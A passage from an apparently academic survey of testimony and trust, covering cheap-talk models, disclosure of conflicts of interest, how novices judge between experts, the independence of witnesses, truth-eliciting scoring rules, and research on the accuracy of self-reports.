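Fewer intervals fit when the bias is larger. Two fit only if 4*b* is less than 1, so she can convey nothing if the bias is 1/4 or more. With a bias of 1/100, seven fit. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, points out that the words themselves don't matter, so she could use the names of football teams if both sides understood them. He also notes that communication may fail even when the bias is small. If the director ignores everything she says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she chooses them at random, he is right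 to ignore them.

The conflict hurts the source as well as the hearer. With three intervals, the hearer's average loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if he learns nothing. The source's average loss is always higher than his by *b*², or 0.0025, so it is about 0.018. If she could commit to telling the exact truth, her average loss would fall to 0.0025, but she cannot make him believe that she won't exaggerate.

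A source who agrees with her hearer about small numbers may still give imprecise information about large ones. Dickhaut, Kaplan and Mukherji (1992), in an article also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, examined a source whose bias grows in proportion to the true number. If she always wants 3% more than the true number, on a scale from 0 to 1, she and the hearer agree at zero, and she can divide the scale into as many intervals as she likes. But the extra intervals are all close to zero, and the top one still runs from about 0.71 to 1.

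Crawford and Sobel proved that communication also divides the scale into intervals under much more general conditions. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (2021) corrects mistakes in one of the proofs and confirms that the theorem is true.

### What the model leaves out

The director in this model knows exactly how biased the department head is. Real hearers often have to guess, and Cain notes that Crawford and Sobel did not examine this case. The source in their model also speaks only once, so she has no reputation to protect, unlike the source in Sobel's later model of credibility.

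The model also assumes that nobody minds lying. Many people do, and a hearer can learn more from them than their interests alone would suggest. *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006), reports a laboratory test in which one player knew a number and sent a message about it to another, who then chose an action. As the model predicts, senders conveyed less when the two players' interests differed more. But their messages were more informative than in the model's most informative equilibrium, and receivers relied on them more than the model predicts.

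A dislike of lying is one possible explanation, but some participants may not have worked out how to exploit the other player. The difference matters outside the laboratory, because an experienced salesman may know how to exploit a buyer and have no dislike of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* modifies the theory by assuming that lying makes the speaker worse off.

### Three grounds for expecting sincerity

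A hearer may have other reasons to expect a source to be sincere. Suppose a newspaper editor receives an unsigned letter saying that a safety inspector has been approving bridges he never visited. The writer claims to work in the inspector's office. The editor cannot trace the writer and does not expect to hear from him again.

The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that people trust those whose interests "encapsulate" their own. On his view, I trust you if I think you have a reason of your own to take my interests seriously, usually because you want our relationship to continue. A newspaper's regular source may have such a reason if she values the editor's attention and would lose it by misleading him.

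Encapsulated interests differ from interests that merely coincide. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero recalls a story about the officials who had to prepare China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000, and who were on a flight when the year began. They had an excellent reason to make sure the computers worked, even if they cared nothing about the other passengers, but passengers could rely on that reason only while the officials were on board.

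The editor cannot appeal to encapsulated interest, because the writer has no relationship with him to protect. If the writer kept sending letters under a pseudonym, he could build a reputation to protect, though he could also abandon the name after one profitable lie.

Penalties give a speaker a reason to be honest even if he never deals with the hearer again. A witness who testifies under oath risks prosecution for perjury. But as with the auditor's checks, a penalty deters only people who might face it. The anonymous writer loses nothing if the editor discovers that the letter is false, so even certain discovery would not deter him from lying. Anonymity removes some motives for lying, because it prevents him from collecting a reward or becoming famous, but he could still lie out of a grudge against the inspector.

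Richard Moran's assurance view gives a different account of why hearers may believe speakers. Someone who tells another person that something is so takes responsibility for its truth, and Moran thinks this gives the hearer a reason to believe it that differs from ordinary evidence. Suppose a detective finds a suspect's handkerchief at a crime scene. If he learns that someone left it there for him to find, it is no longer evidence against the suspect. But a witness who says "I saw him there" openly intends the detective to believe her, and this does not weaken her statement, because she has taken responsibility for its truth.

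The account explains why people feel wronged, and not just mistaken, when someone lies to them. It is less clear how the assurance makes a belief more likely to be true, since a liar gives the same assurance as an honest speaker. Jennifer Lackey also objects that an eavesdropper can have as good a reason to believe a statement as the person the speaker addressed, although the speaker assured only that person.

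The anonymous letter to the editor makes the first difficulty worse. Its writer can solemnly promise that every word is true, and he does wrong if it isn't, but he has made sure that nobody can hold him to account. His promise may give the editor a right to complain, but the editor has nobody to complain to. It seems to give the editor little reason to think the writer is sincere.

None of the three grounds supports taking the anonymous writer's word, but the editor may still reasonably send a reporter to check the story, especially if the letter names bridges and dates.

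### Statements against interest

When a speaker says something that harms her own interests, a hearer can often rule out the most obvious motive for lying. Suppose nine in ten mechanics are dishonest and always recommend new brakes, while the honest ones are right 99% of the time. A mechanic who tells a customer that her brakes are fine must be honest, so this statement is 99 times as likely if the brakes are sound as if they are worn. A recommendation to replace them is only about 1.1 times as likely if they are worn as if they are sound.

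American law uses a similar idea. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its content is true. The Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so contrary to her interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. For example, she might have admitted to a debt or a crime.

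In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that really incriminate the speaker. Police had caught a man with cocaine in his rented car, and he admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Williamson. A prisoner who hopes for a shorter sentence may have a strong interest in blaming somebody else, and a true admission about himself can make the accusation more convincing.

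A source can also make a small admission to gain credibility. Cain cites research by Mercer (2005), who found that managers seem more credible, at least in the short term, when they disclose bad news about future earnings. A manager who understands this may admit a minor problem to hide a larger one. The hearer can also misjudge what the speaker wants. Someone who confesses to a crime may be protecting her son, so the confession would serve the interest she cares about most.

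A statement against interest is good evidence that the speaker believes it, but it gives the hearer no additional reason to think her competent. A mechanic who honestly says that the brakes are fine may have overlooked a leak.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Many rules require doctors, auditors and financial advisers to disclose their interests, on the assumption that hearers can then allow for those interests more easily. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure has this effect.

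In one experiment, 147 undergraduates played either advisors or estimators. The estimators had to guess the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06, with an average of $18.16. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and they earned more for accurate guesses. The advisors could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each estimator read an advisor's written suggestion before guessing.

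Cain describes three versions of the experiment. In the first, advisors earned more if the estimators guessed accurately, and the estimators knew this. In the second, advisors earned more if the estimators guessed high, but the estimators did not know. In the third, advisors again earned more if the estimators guessed high, and the estimators learned this from a notice in bold type directly below each suggestion.

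The advisors suggested $16.48 on average when they earned more for accuracy, $20.16 when they had an undisclosed conflict of interest, and $24.16 when the experimenters disclosed it. Advisors also recorded their own best estimates and could earn money if these were accurate. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $3.32 more than they believed, and those with a disclosed conflict exaggerated significantly more.

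Disclosure therefore raised the average suggestion by $4. To avoid being worse off, estimators would have had to subtract about $4 more than they did without disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* notes that estimators correctly expected inflated advice, but according to Cain and colleagues, people generally do not discount such advice enough, even after disclosure.

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why advisors exaggerate more after disclosure, and examined both further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). An advisor who expects the hearer to discount her advice may inflate it to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. If so, disclosure can weaken the dislike of lying, which Crawford and Sobel left out of their model.

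People find it hard to discount a number once they have seen it. Cain describes an experiment he ran with Moore, in which 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, some that it came from a person who wanted them to answer too low, and some that it was random. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

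In other experiments, disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found this when hearers received feedback and advisors could build reputations, and Church and Kuang found it when hearers could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker reply that the advisors in these experiments knew the true value to within a narrow range. An advisor who gave a figure outside that range was plainly lying, and hearers could discover the lie or the experimenters' system could punish it automatically. But real doctors and analysts can usually say that they made an honest judgement.

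Cain was defending his own earlier work here, so he had an interest in the dispute. But Church and Kuang acknowledged, against their own interest, that the threat of punishment might be less effective where people cannot tell bias from bad luck. Disclosure seems most likely to help when the hearer can later recognise a lie, which is often impossible for a hearer who cannot see what the source sees. The coin experiments also have limits, since students who advise strangers anonymously may feel less responsible for them than doctors feel for their patients.

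Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on a patient. Cain and Banker describe studies in which people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more obliged to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. They complied less when they could decide without the advisor watching. A patient who has just heard that her surgeon owns shares in the company that makes an implant may do better to decide at home.

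### Interests the hearer cannot see

Guerrero asks what laymen should believe when experts' interests may differ from theirs and laymen do not know which experts are biased. He considers cases where the expert and the layman both know that the expert understands a whole field much better than the layman does, and where the layman has at least some reason not to trust her completely. Dealings with lawyers, politicians, mechanics and manufacturers are often like this.

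Guerrero argues that a layman in this position is not justified in believing an expert merely because she said so. People are entitled to believe testimony by default only if they have no special reason for doubt, and the expert's possible interests are such a reason. Guerrero also denies that the layman would gain knowledge, even if the expert knows the truth and tells it, because the layman could easily have met an expert who misled him and would have believed her too. The layman would first need evidence about the expert's incentives and honesty. Guerrero compares such testimony to perception in a fun house with distorting mirrors, where nobody should simply trust their eyes.

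Guerrero suspects that people are in such situations often, "maybe mostly", but admits that nobody has good data on this. He also acknowledges a possible reply to his argument about luck. Some philosophers would say that if the layman is in fact dealing with a good expert, his belief is safe enough to count as knowledge, even though he could not have told her from a bad one, but Guerrero doubts this.

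Guerrero's conclusion seems too strong if it means that the expert's word gives no support at all. When nine in ten mechanics are honest, a recommendation to replace the brakes still has a ratio of about 9, even though the customer cannot tell which mechanics are dishonest. Guerrero is right that her reason to believe the recommendation depends on evidence about mechanics, because she cannot calculate the ratio without some idea of how many are honest.

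Disclosing a salesman's interests would help a customer only if it told her something new, and as Guerrero observes, everybody already knows that a salesman wants to sell. Disclosure forms also seldom cover some of the interests experts have, such as wanting to become famous or to see their own theory win. Guerrero thinks records of an expert's integrity would be more useful. These could show, for example, whether she has faked data, quoted opponents out of context, refused to publish results that went against her, or sold her opinion.

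Rewards and penalties can also bring an expert's interests closer to the layman's, as when a lawyer earns a fee only if she wins. Guerrero points out that this works only if the layman can observe some result. A badly chosen target can make matters worse. For example, some executives whose pay depends on the share price have committed fraud to raise it. Where the method succeeds, it avoids the problem of trust rather than solving it, because the layman no longer has to trust the expert's word.

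Guerrero proposes a neutrally managed public database of experts that would record their qualifications, past successes and lapses of integrity. Courts and journalists could pick experts from it at random, which would stop a lawyer from consulting 20 experts and presenting the only one who agreed with him. But random selection would not remove a bias that all the experts in a field share. Goldman worries about such biases. For instance, researchers who compete with other fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, so a layman might hear the same exaggeration from every one he asks.

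## Several sources: agreement, disagreement and independence

A layman who suspects one expert of bias can ask another. If the two agree, he has to decide how much the extra opinion adds, and if they disagree, he has to decide whom to believe. Goldman called the choice between rival experts the novice/2-expert problem. The novice has to choose without relying on his own opinions about the subject. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other has a similar problem, but he can often learn whether each was really at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asked whether novices can find comparable evidence about experts, and listed five possible sources:

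1. The arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's.
2. The agreement of other experts with one side.
3. Appraisals by "meta-experts", who judge how much expertise others have.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

A novice can examine one expert's interests or track record without hearing from anyone else, but needs at least two speakers to compare arguments or count who agrees. Goldman classed degrees and other credentials as both appraisals and a kind of agreement, since examiners pass a trainee once she has mastered the methods and accepts the facts that they consider fundamental.

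### Performance in argument

Suppose two engineers, Ruth and Karl, disagree about whether a bridge is safe. Ruth's argument gives a novice what Goldman called direct justification if hearing it justifies him in believing its premises and in thinking that they support its conclusion. Novices can rarely get this from a technical argument, especially when another expert, like Karl, disputes the premises.

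The novice may notice, however, that Ruth answers every point Karl raises, while Karl leaves most of hers unanswered. He cannot tell whether her answers are correct. But if the best explanation of her performance is that she knows more about bridges, her conclusion is more likely to be right than Karl's. Goldman called this indirect justification. If the better-informed of two engineers does better in this way four times in five, Ruth's performance has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of her being better informed. If a debating coach could have prepared her to perform equally well without that knowledge, the ratio is 1.

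Goldman thought quick, smooth replies were even weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. He cited Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where it can earn people a lot of money, as in the days of the sophists and in adversarial courts today.

Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, doubts that performance in argument carries much weight as evidence of expertise. A quack may raise as many objections as a real expert and answer just as fast. A novice who tried to count only the good objections would need expertise to identify them. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that a debate can expose someone who barely knows the subject. But he expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts unless the experts are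 also skilled debaters.

### Counting the experts who agree

A novice might instead side with whichever view more experts hold. Goldman objected with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers give no more reason to accept the guru's opinion than the guru does alone, even though each of them is as reliable as he is.

The arithmetic is easiest to see with two lookouts, Ada and Bea, who shout at the same rates as the first lookout (60% when there is a tiger, 20% when there isn't). Ada's shout therefore takes a villager from even odds to 75%. Then Bea shouts too. If *T* means that there is a tiger, and *A* and *B* are the two shouts, their combined ratio is

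$$\frac{P(A \wedge B \mid T)}{P(A \wedge B \mid \neg T)} = \frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(A \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A \wedge T)}{P(B \mid A \wedge \neg T)}$$

The last fraction measures what Bea's shout adds to Ada's. If they watch from different trees and neither can hear the other, their reports are conditionally independent, meaning that they are linked only by whether there is a tiger. The last fraction is then 60/20, the combined ratio is 9, and the villager's confidence that there is a tiger rises to 90%. If Bea would repeat Ada's shout whether or not there was a tiger, the last fraction is 1 and his confidence stays at 75%.

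Even if Bea repeats only 40% of Ada's shouts, her agreement adds nothing as long as she is no more likely to repeat a true shout than a false one. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. If Bea instead copies Ada half the time and looks for herself the other half, she will join 80% of Ada's true shouts and 60% of her false ones, so the combined ratio is 4 and the villager's confidence reaches 80%. He should be just as confident if he thinks it equally likely that Bea always copies and that she always looks for herself.

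Conditionally independent reports still tend to occur together. When the chance of a tiger is 50%, Bea shouts from her own tree 40% of the time overall, but 50% of the time when Ada shouts, because both of them respond to tigers.

A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If a hundred people repeat a single report with a ratio of 3, their combined ratio is still 3. Three independent dissenters whose reports each have a ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 27, so the novice should favour the dissenters by 9 to 1.

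A novice needs some reason to think that the experts would not all have made the same mistake before he gives extra weight to the number who agree. For example, they may have done separate experiments, or one may have examined the other's reasons and been ready to reject them. John Pollock suggested that a novice may assume independence unless he has evidence against it. Goldman replied that two people who work in the same field have very often learned from the same third person.

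Experts who never influence each other can still share a source of error. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, adapt a case from Zach Barnett (not the Barnett who discussed Roxanne's fuel gauge). Laboratory experts have two tests for gluten in a pizza, each right 95% of the time. One expert uses the first test and finds no gluten, while 1,001 experts use the second and find some. If everyone carried out their test perfectly, any error comes from the test itself, so the thousand additional experts add no evidence and the hearer should consider the two results equally likely to be correct.

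But independence does not always make agreement more reliable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, examines Finnur Dellsén's attempt to prove that agreement among more independent experts is better evidence. The proof assumes that independent and dependent groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so under this assumption their additional agreements are all mistakes. If instead both groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is false, the conclusion reverses.

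Working independently, Ada and Bea both shout on 36% of the occasions when there is a tiger and 4% of those when there isn't, a ratio of 9. Suppose they start comparing what they have seen, and the first figure rises to 54% while the second stays at 4%. The ratio is now 13.5, so their agreement is stronger evidence of a tiger, though each could be shouting as often as before. Wright concludes that autonomy is valuable because it lets a group draw on more critical viewpoints, which requires members who differ in skills and knowledge. Ten identical experts who decide separately in effect check the same evidence ten times.

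### Followers who choose whom to follow

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argued against what he called Goldman's non-independence principle, under which a hearer who knows that two people's opinions are totally non-independent should give no weight to more than one of them. (He is not the C. A. J. Coady who wrote about the definition of testimony.) Alves and Posselt explain Coady's objection with his example of people who believe whatever a certain weather forecaster says because they know his record. These people may be poor forecasters but good judges of forecasters, in which case their agreement gives others more reason to believe the forecaster.

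Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive. Even if most climate scientists had taken their belief in man-made climate change from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to judge which colleagues to believe. Jennifer Lackey similarly argues that an expert who relies entirely on a colleague can add support if she has considered the colleague's reliability and watched for defeaters.

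Coady is right about these followers, but Goldman's equation already allows for them. Suppose Ada is equally likely to be one of the sharp-eyed lookouts or one of those who shout half the time whether or not there is a tiger. Her shout alone should then raise a villager's confidence that there is a tiger from 50% to 70%. Bea never looks at the forest. She repeats Ada's shout only if she thinks Ada is sharp-eyed, and she judges lookouts correctly 80% of the time. When she repeats the shout, the villager should be 82% sure that there is a tiger. Bea is more likely to repeat a true shout than a false one, because true shouts come more often from sharp-eyed lookouts. So although she relies on Ada completely, she is not a non-discriminating reflector.

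Bea's endorsement of Ada counts only once, however. If the villager already knew that Bea considered Ada sharp-eyed, Ada's shout alone would have raised his confidence to 82%, and he would learn nothing when Bea repeated it. Barnett, replying to Lackey, similarly argues that agreement a hearer could have predicted adds nothing, though the follower's good opinion of her source may already have added something. If a hundred other villagers trust Ada only because Bea does, they are Bea's blind followers, and their agreement adds nothing, as in the guru's case.

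Economists have studied a related danger called an information cascade, which Coady also discusses. If people choose between two restaurants one after another, and the first two pick the same one, the third may sensibly follow them even if his own information slightly favours the other. Everyone after him may do the same, so a long queue can reflect only the first two people's information.

Coady extends his argument to rumours. People tend to pass on the ones they find plausible, so he thinks a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra rejects this, because a group with false beliefs will find false rumours plausible, as medieval anti-Semites did with the blood libel. Workplace rumours tend to be accurate, but in workplaces the hearers have a stake in the truth, several people have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable.

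### Weak witnesses who tell the same story

Agreement can be strong evidence even when each report is weak on its own. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same detailed story. A false witness could have told any of many stories, so the witnesses would be very unlikely to agree unless they were telling the truth.

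Suppose one of 100 equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness has a 10% chance of having recognised the culprit and otherwise guesses at random. If one witness names a man, the chance that he is guilty rises from 1% to 11%. If a second witness independently names him, it rises to 60%, and a third raises it to 95%.

Lewis held that each report needs some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour later argued that agreement could support a belief even without this. Erik Olsson answered in *Against Coherence* (2005) that it cannot if the witnesses are independent. If all three witnesses guess, each has a 1% chance of naming this man whether or not he is guilty. Every report then has a ratio of 1, so he is still 1% likely to be guilty after all three have named him.

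Mistaken witnesses must also be unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a newspaper has printed one suspect's photograph, and witnesses who guess now pick him half the time. Each accusation against him is then only about 1.2 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and after three accusations the chance that he is guilty is still below 2%.

Witnesses often describe different details instead of repeating one claim, and it is tempting to think that a story is more probable when its details fit together better. Olsson, and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), proved versions of a result that no measure of fit can guarantee this, even for independent and equally reliable witnesses. Suppose three witnesses each report one detail, and each report has a ratio of *r*. If $a_k$ was the chance, before they spoke, that exactly *k* of the details were false,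 the probability that the whole story is true is now

$$\frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1/r + a_2/r^2 + a_3/r^3}$$

Suppose a burglary story and a fraud story each have a 10% chance of being wholly true before any witness testifies. The burglary story has a 20% chance of containing one false detail and a 70% chance of containing three. The fraud story has a 10% chance of containing one and an 80% chance of containing two. If *r* is 2, the burglary story is more probable after the testimony, at 35% against 29%. If *r* is 20, the fraud story is more probable, at 93% against 91%. A ranking based only on how well the details fit together would get one of these comparisons wrong, so the hearer also needs to know how reliable the witnesses are.

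### Scoring reports when the truth never arrives

A hearer who will never learn the truth can still reward people according to how their reports compare with other people's. Paying for agreement with the majority would be a mistake, because anyone with an unusual experience would have a reason to hide it. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec proposed asking each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. She earns a prediction score for accuracy and an information score if her own answer is more common than people predicted:

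$$\text{information score} = \ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave this answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}$$

The average here is a geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions instead of adding them.

Suppose a clinic asks many patients whether a drug leaves a metallic taste. At first, they all think the taste affects either 40% or 10% of patients, with equal probability. A patient who notices the taste becomes 80% sure of the higher rate and predicts that 34% will say yes. A patient who doesn't notice it predicts 22%. If everyone is honest and the true rate is 40%, the average prediction is about 26%, so "yes" scores 0.42 and "no" scores −0.20. If the true rate is 10%, "yes" scores −0.83 and "no" scores 0.16. A patient who notices the taste can therefore expect to score 0.17 by saying yes and −0.12 by saying no, even though she thinks most patients will say no.

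The method works because people treat their own experience as evidence of what others have experienced, so they expect it to be more common than other people predict. Prelec assumed that everyone starts with the same beliefs, that people with the same experience draw the same conclusions from it, and that the group is large. Each person must also expect the others to be honest.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). With this method, the clinic asks each patient only for their own answer, but it has to know the patients' starting beliefs. It treats "yes" as a forecast that another patient, chosen at random, has a 34% chance of saying yes, and "no" as a forecast of 22%. It then scores the forecast against what that other patient says. Under the scoring rule Huang used for coin tosses, a patient who notices the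 taste expects a score of 0.776 for telling the truth and 0.761 for lying. If this difference is too small to motivate patients, the clinic can increase the payments.

Both methods are vulnerable to patients who coordinate their answers. If everyone agrees to say no, peer prediction gives each of them a score of 0.95, well above what they would get by being honest. Prelec's information score is zero when everyone gives the same answer and predicted it, so it removes that incentive. But if all the patients swapped "yes" and "no" and adjusted their predictions to match, they would score exactly as well as honest patients. At best, these methods give people a reason to be sincere, but they don't correct a mistake that everyone makes, such as blaming the drug for a taste that comes from the clinic's water.

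### Whether novices can apply the criteria

Levy agrees that people use Goldman's criteria but denies that the criteria can show which novices are trusting the right experts. Independence, for example, is hard for a novice to judge because every scientist relies on colleagues, and how much reliance is appropriate varies between fields. To know whether climate sceptics are right to accuse climate scientists of groupthink, a novice would have to know how climate scientists normally depend on one another, which takes expertise. Levy sees similar problems with credentials and biases, because in lasting disputes both sides have well-qualified supporters and accuse each other of bad motives.

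Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges questions in another field. Levy argues that if even experts are unreliable when they do this, novices who judge between experts can hardly do better. He thinks people can use the criteria only to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to the scientists it employs. Someone who trusts unreliable institutions can check credentials just as carefully and still believe the wrong people. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, also argues that the public is not equipped to judge between experts who disagree.

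Grundmann was not replying to Levy, but his account suggests an answer. He admits that counting the experts who agree is circular if the novice cannot already recognise an expert. But he thinks a novice can reasonably treat members of the scientific community as experts in a minimal sense, because science, when it works properly, selects trained people and rewards them for criticising each other. The novice can then look for agreement among them, but should stop trusting them if he learns that the community has violated its own standards, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko.

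Levy could object that this only moves the novice's trust to scientific institutions. The best reply is that novices have some evidence about those institutions that doesn't depend on trusting them. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. A novice also doesn't have to know exactly how independent two experts are. The villager's confidence still rose from 75% to 80% when she was unsure whether Bea had copied Ada. Levy himself notes that judging between two answers may take less expertise than finding one.

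Levy's argument is much stronger when the imitators are skilled, because they copy whatever indicators novices look for, as the poor lookouts did when they put on red scarves. He points out that disputes tend not to last where track records are easy to read, so the criteria help least in the disputes that remain. He recommends improving the indicators so that genuine experts are easier to tell from charlatans. Trade associations did something similar for buyers who no longer knew their sellers personally.

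### When only one source has access

Only the patient can feel her toothache, so her dentist cannot get a second firsthand report of it. If her husband says the tooth hurts, but knows this only because she told him, he adds no evidence. But he may also know that she rarely complains, which is evidence about how far to trust her, like Bea's opinion of Ada.

Other patients can tell the dentist what similar teeth usually feel like. If 80% of patients with this much decay report severe pain, and the dentist has reason to believe them, she can be about 80% confident that this patient is in severe pain before the patient speaks. But she cannot learn from their reports whether this patient is one of the other 20%. Prelec's method would not help either if the patient could infer nothing about anyone else's pain from her own, because her answer would then not affect her expected information score.

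Asking the patient again the next day has the same limits as checking Roxanne's gauge for consistency. If the patient exaggerated on Monday to get stronger painkillers, she will probably exaggerate on Tuesday too.

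## People's reports about their own minds

A dentist who has no second witness to a toothache may decide she doesn't need one, because patients seem to be the authorities on their own pain. Philosophers have meant several things by this authority, and not all of them would give her a reason to trust a patient's report.

### What the authority might consist in

Alston (1971), in *Varieties of Privileged Access*, collected the claims that philosophers since Descartes had made about people's knowledge of their own present mental states. Some claimed infallibility, meaning that a person cannot have a false belief about such a state. Others claimed only incorrigibility, meaning that nobody else could ever show that the person's belief is false. Alston thought it easier to defend what he called self-warrant, under which the belief is always justified but may still be false. He also described much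 weaker claims, such as that people are in fact rarely mistaken about their own mental states.

Alston doubted that people are infallible or incorrigible about all their mental states. He gave the example of an overprotective mother who keeps her daughter at home because she fears a rival, but sincerely says she only wants to keep the girl safe. She is wrong about her own desires, and other people may be able to show it. Alston thought the question was more open for sensations such as pain, but he mentioned the argument that anyone who recognises a sensation has to apply a general concept to it, and could apply the wrong one.

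Incorrigibility would give a hearer little reason to trust a patient's report of pain. Even if nobody could ever show that she was wrong, she might still be wrong every time, just as Roxanne's fuel gauge might have been. Infallibility would guarantee that her belief was true, but not that she had said what she believed. C. I. Lewis, whom Alston quotes, thought that people could not be mistaken about what is given in their experience but could lie about it.

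The dentist needs much less. Suppose patients in severe pain say so 90% of the time, and patients in milder pain call it severe 30% of the time. A report of severe pain then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the dentist was already 80% confident from the amount of decay that the pain was severe, this report should raise her confidence to 92%. If the patient instead says the pain isn't severe, it should fall to 36%. These patients are often wrong or insincere, and the dentist might sometimes correct them, but she should still listen to them. Their reports only need to have a ratio above 1 and add information she could not have worked out from the tooth.

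### The reasons people give for what they did

A patient may know that her tooth hurts but be wrong about what made it hurt. Psychologists can test what people say about causes by adding or removing a cause and seeing what changes.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed such research and added their own experiments. In one, 52 passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked why they had chosen a pair, and nearly everyone said no when asked whether it had affected them.

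In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and then had to name a detergent, among other things, in a word association task. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as the brand Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

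People also give credit to causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Most people missed one solution until Maier casually set a cord swinging. Then, typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Before swinging the cord, Maier had given some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

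Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by asking themselves what would plausibly cause it, which a stranger could do equally well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a job applicant's file. The experimenters varied five facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such facts would influence the ratings.

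| Rating | Correlation between readers' explanations and the real effects |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 |
| Liking | −0.31 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the explanations matched the pattern of real effects perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated to it. The readers explained their ratings of intelligence very well, but the people who had not seen the file did even better, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups did about equally badly on the other three qualities. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate explanation is evidence of special access only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. A hearer should apply the same standard, since he learns nothing from an explanation he could have supplied himself.

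Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the mental processes they thought people could not report. The critics also reanalysed the data from the job applicant experiment with different statistical tests, and found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

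Most of these experiments also show what influenced a group, not what influenced any one person. If a word pair raises the share of students who answer "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those who give that answer would have given it anyway. "My mother uses it" may be the correct explanation for them.

*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's pessimism with Ericsson and Simon's 1984 argument that verbal reports can be a rich source of data if researchers combine them with other evidence. The two sides disagree less than it seems. Ericsson and Simon especially valued the reports of people who think aloud while they solve a problem. Someone who mutters "carry the four" is reporting what she is thinking, and doesn't have to know what made her think it. Nisbett and Wilson agreed that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they have.

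### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving a false explanation. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

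Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to no more than 26%. People noticed more often if they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces looked very different. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed but were afraid to say so.

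Some participants gave reasons that could not have been true, such as saying they had picked a woman for her dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Three raters scored the explanations without knowing which ones followed a switch, and found that people were as confident, detailed and emotional about choices they had not made as about choices they had. A hearer therefore could not have used a speaker's confidence to tell a true explanation from an invented one.

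Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, got similar results with jam and tea. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters exchanged cinnamon-apple jam for bitter grapefruit.

These experiments don't show that people usually invent the reasons for their real choices. A participant handed the wrong photograph may truthfully describe what he now likes about it, and be wrong only in thinking that this was why he chose it. Some participants also gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when they were holding a photograph of a solemn woman.

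### Mistakes about present experience

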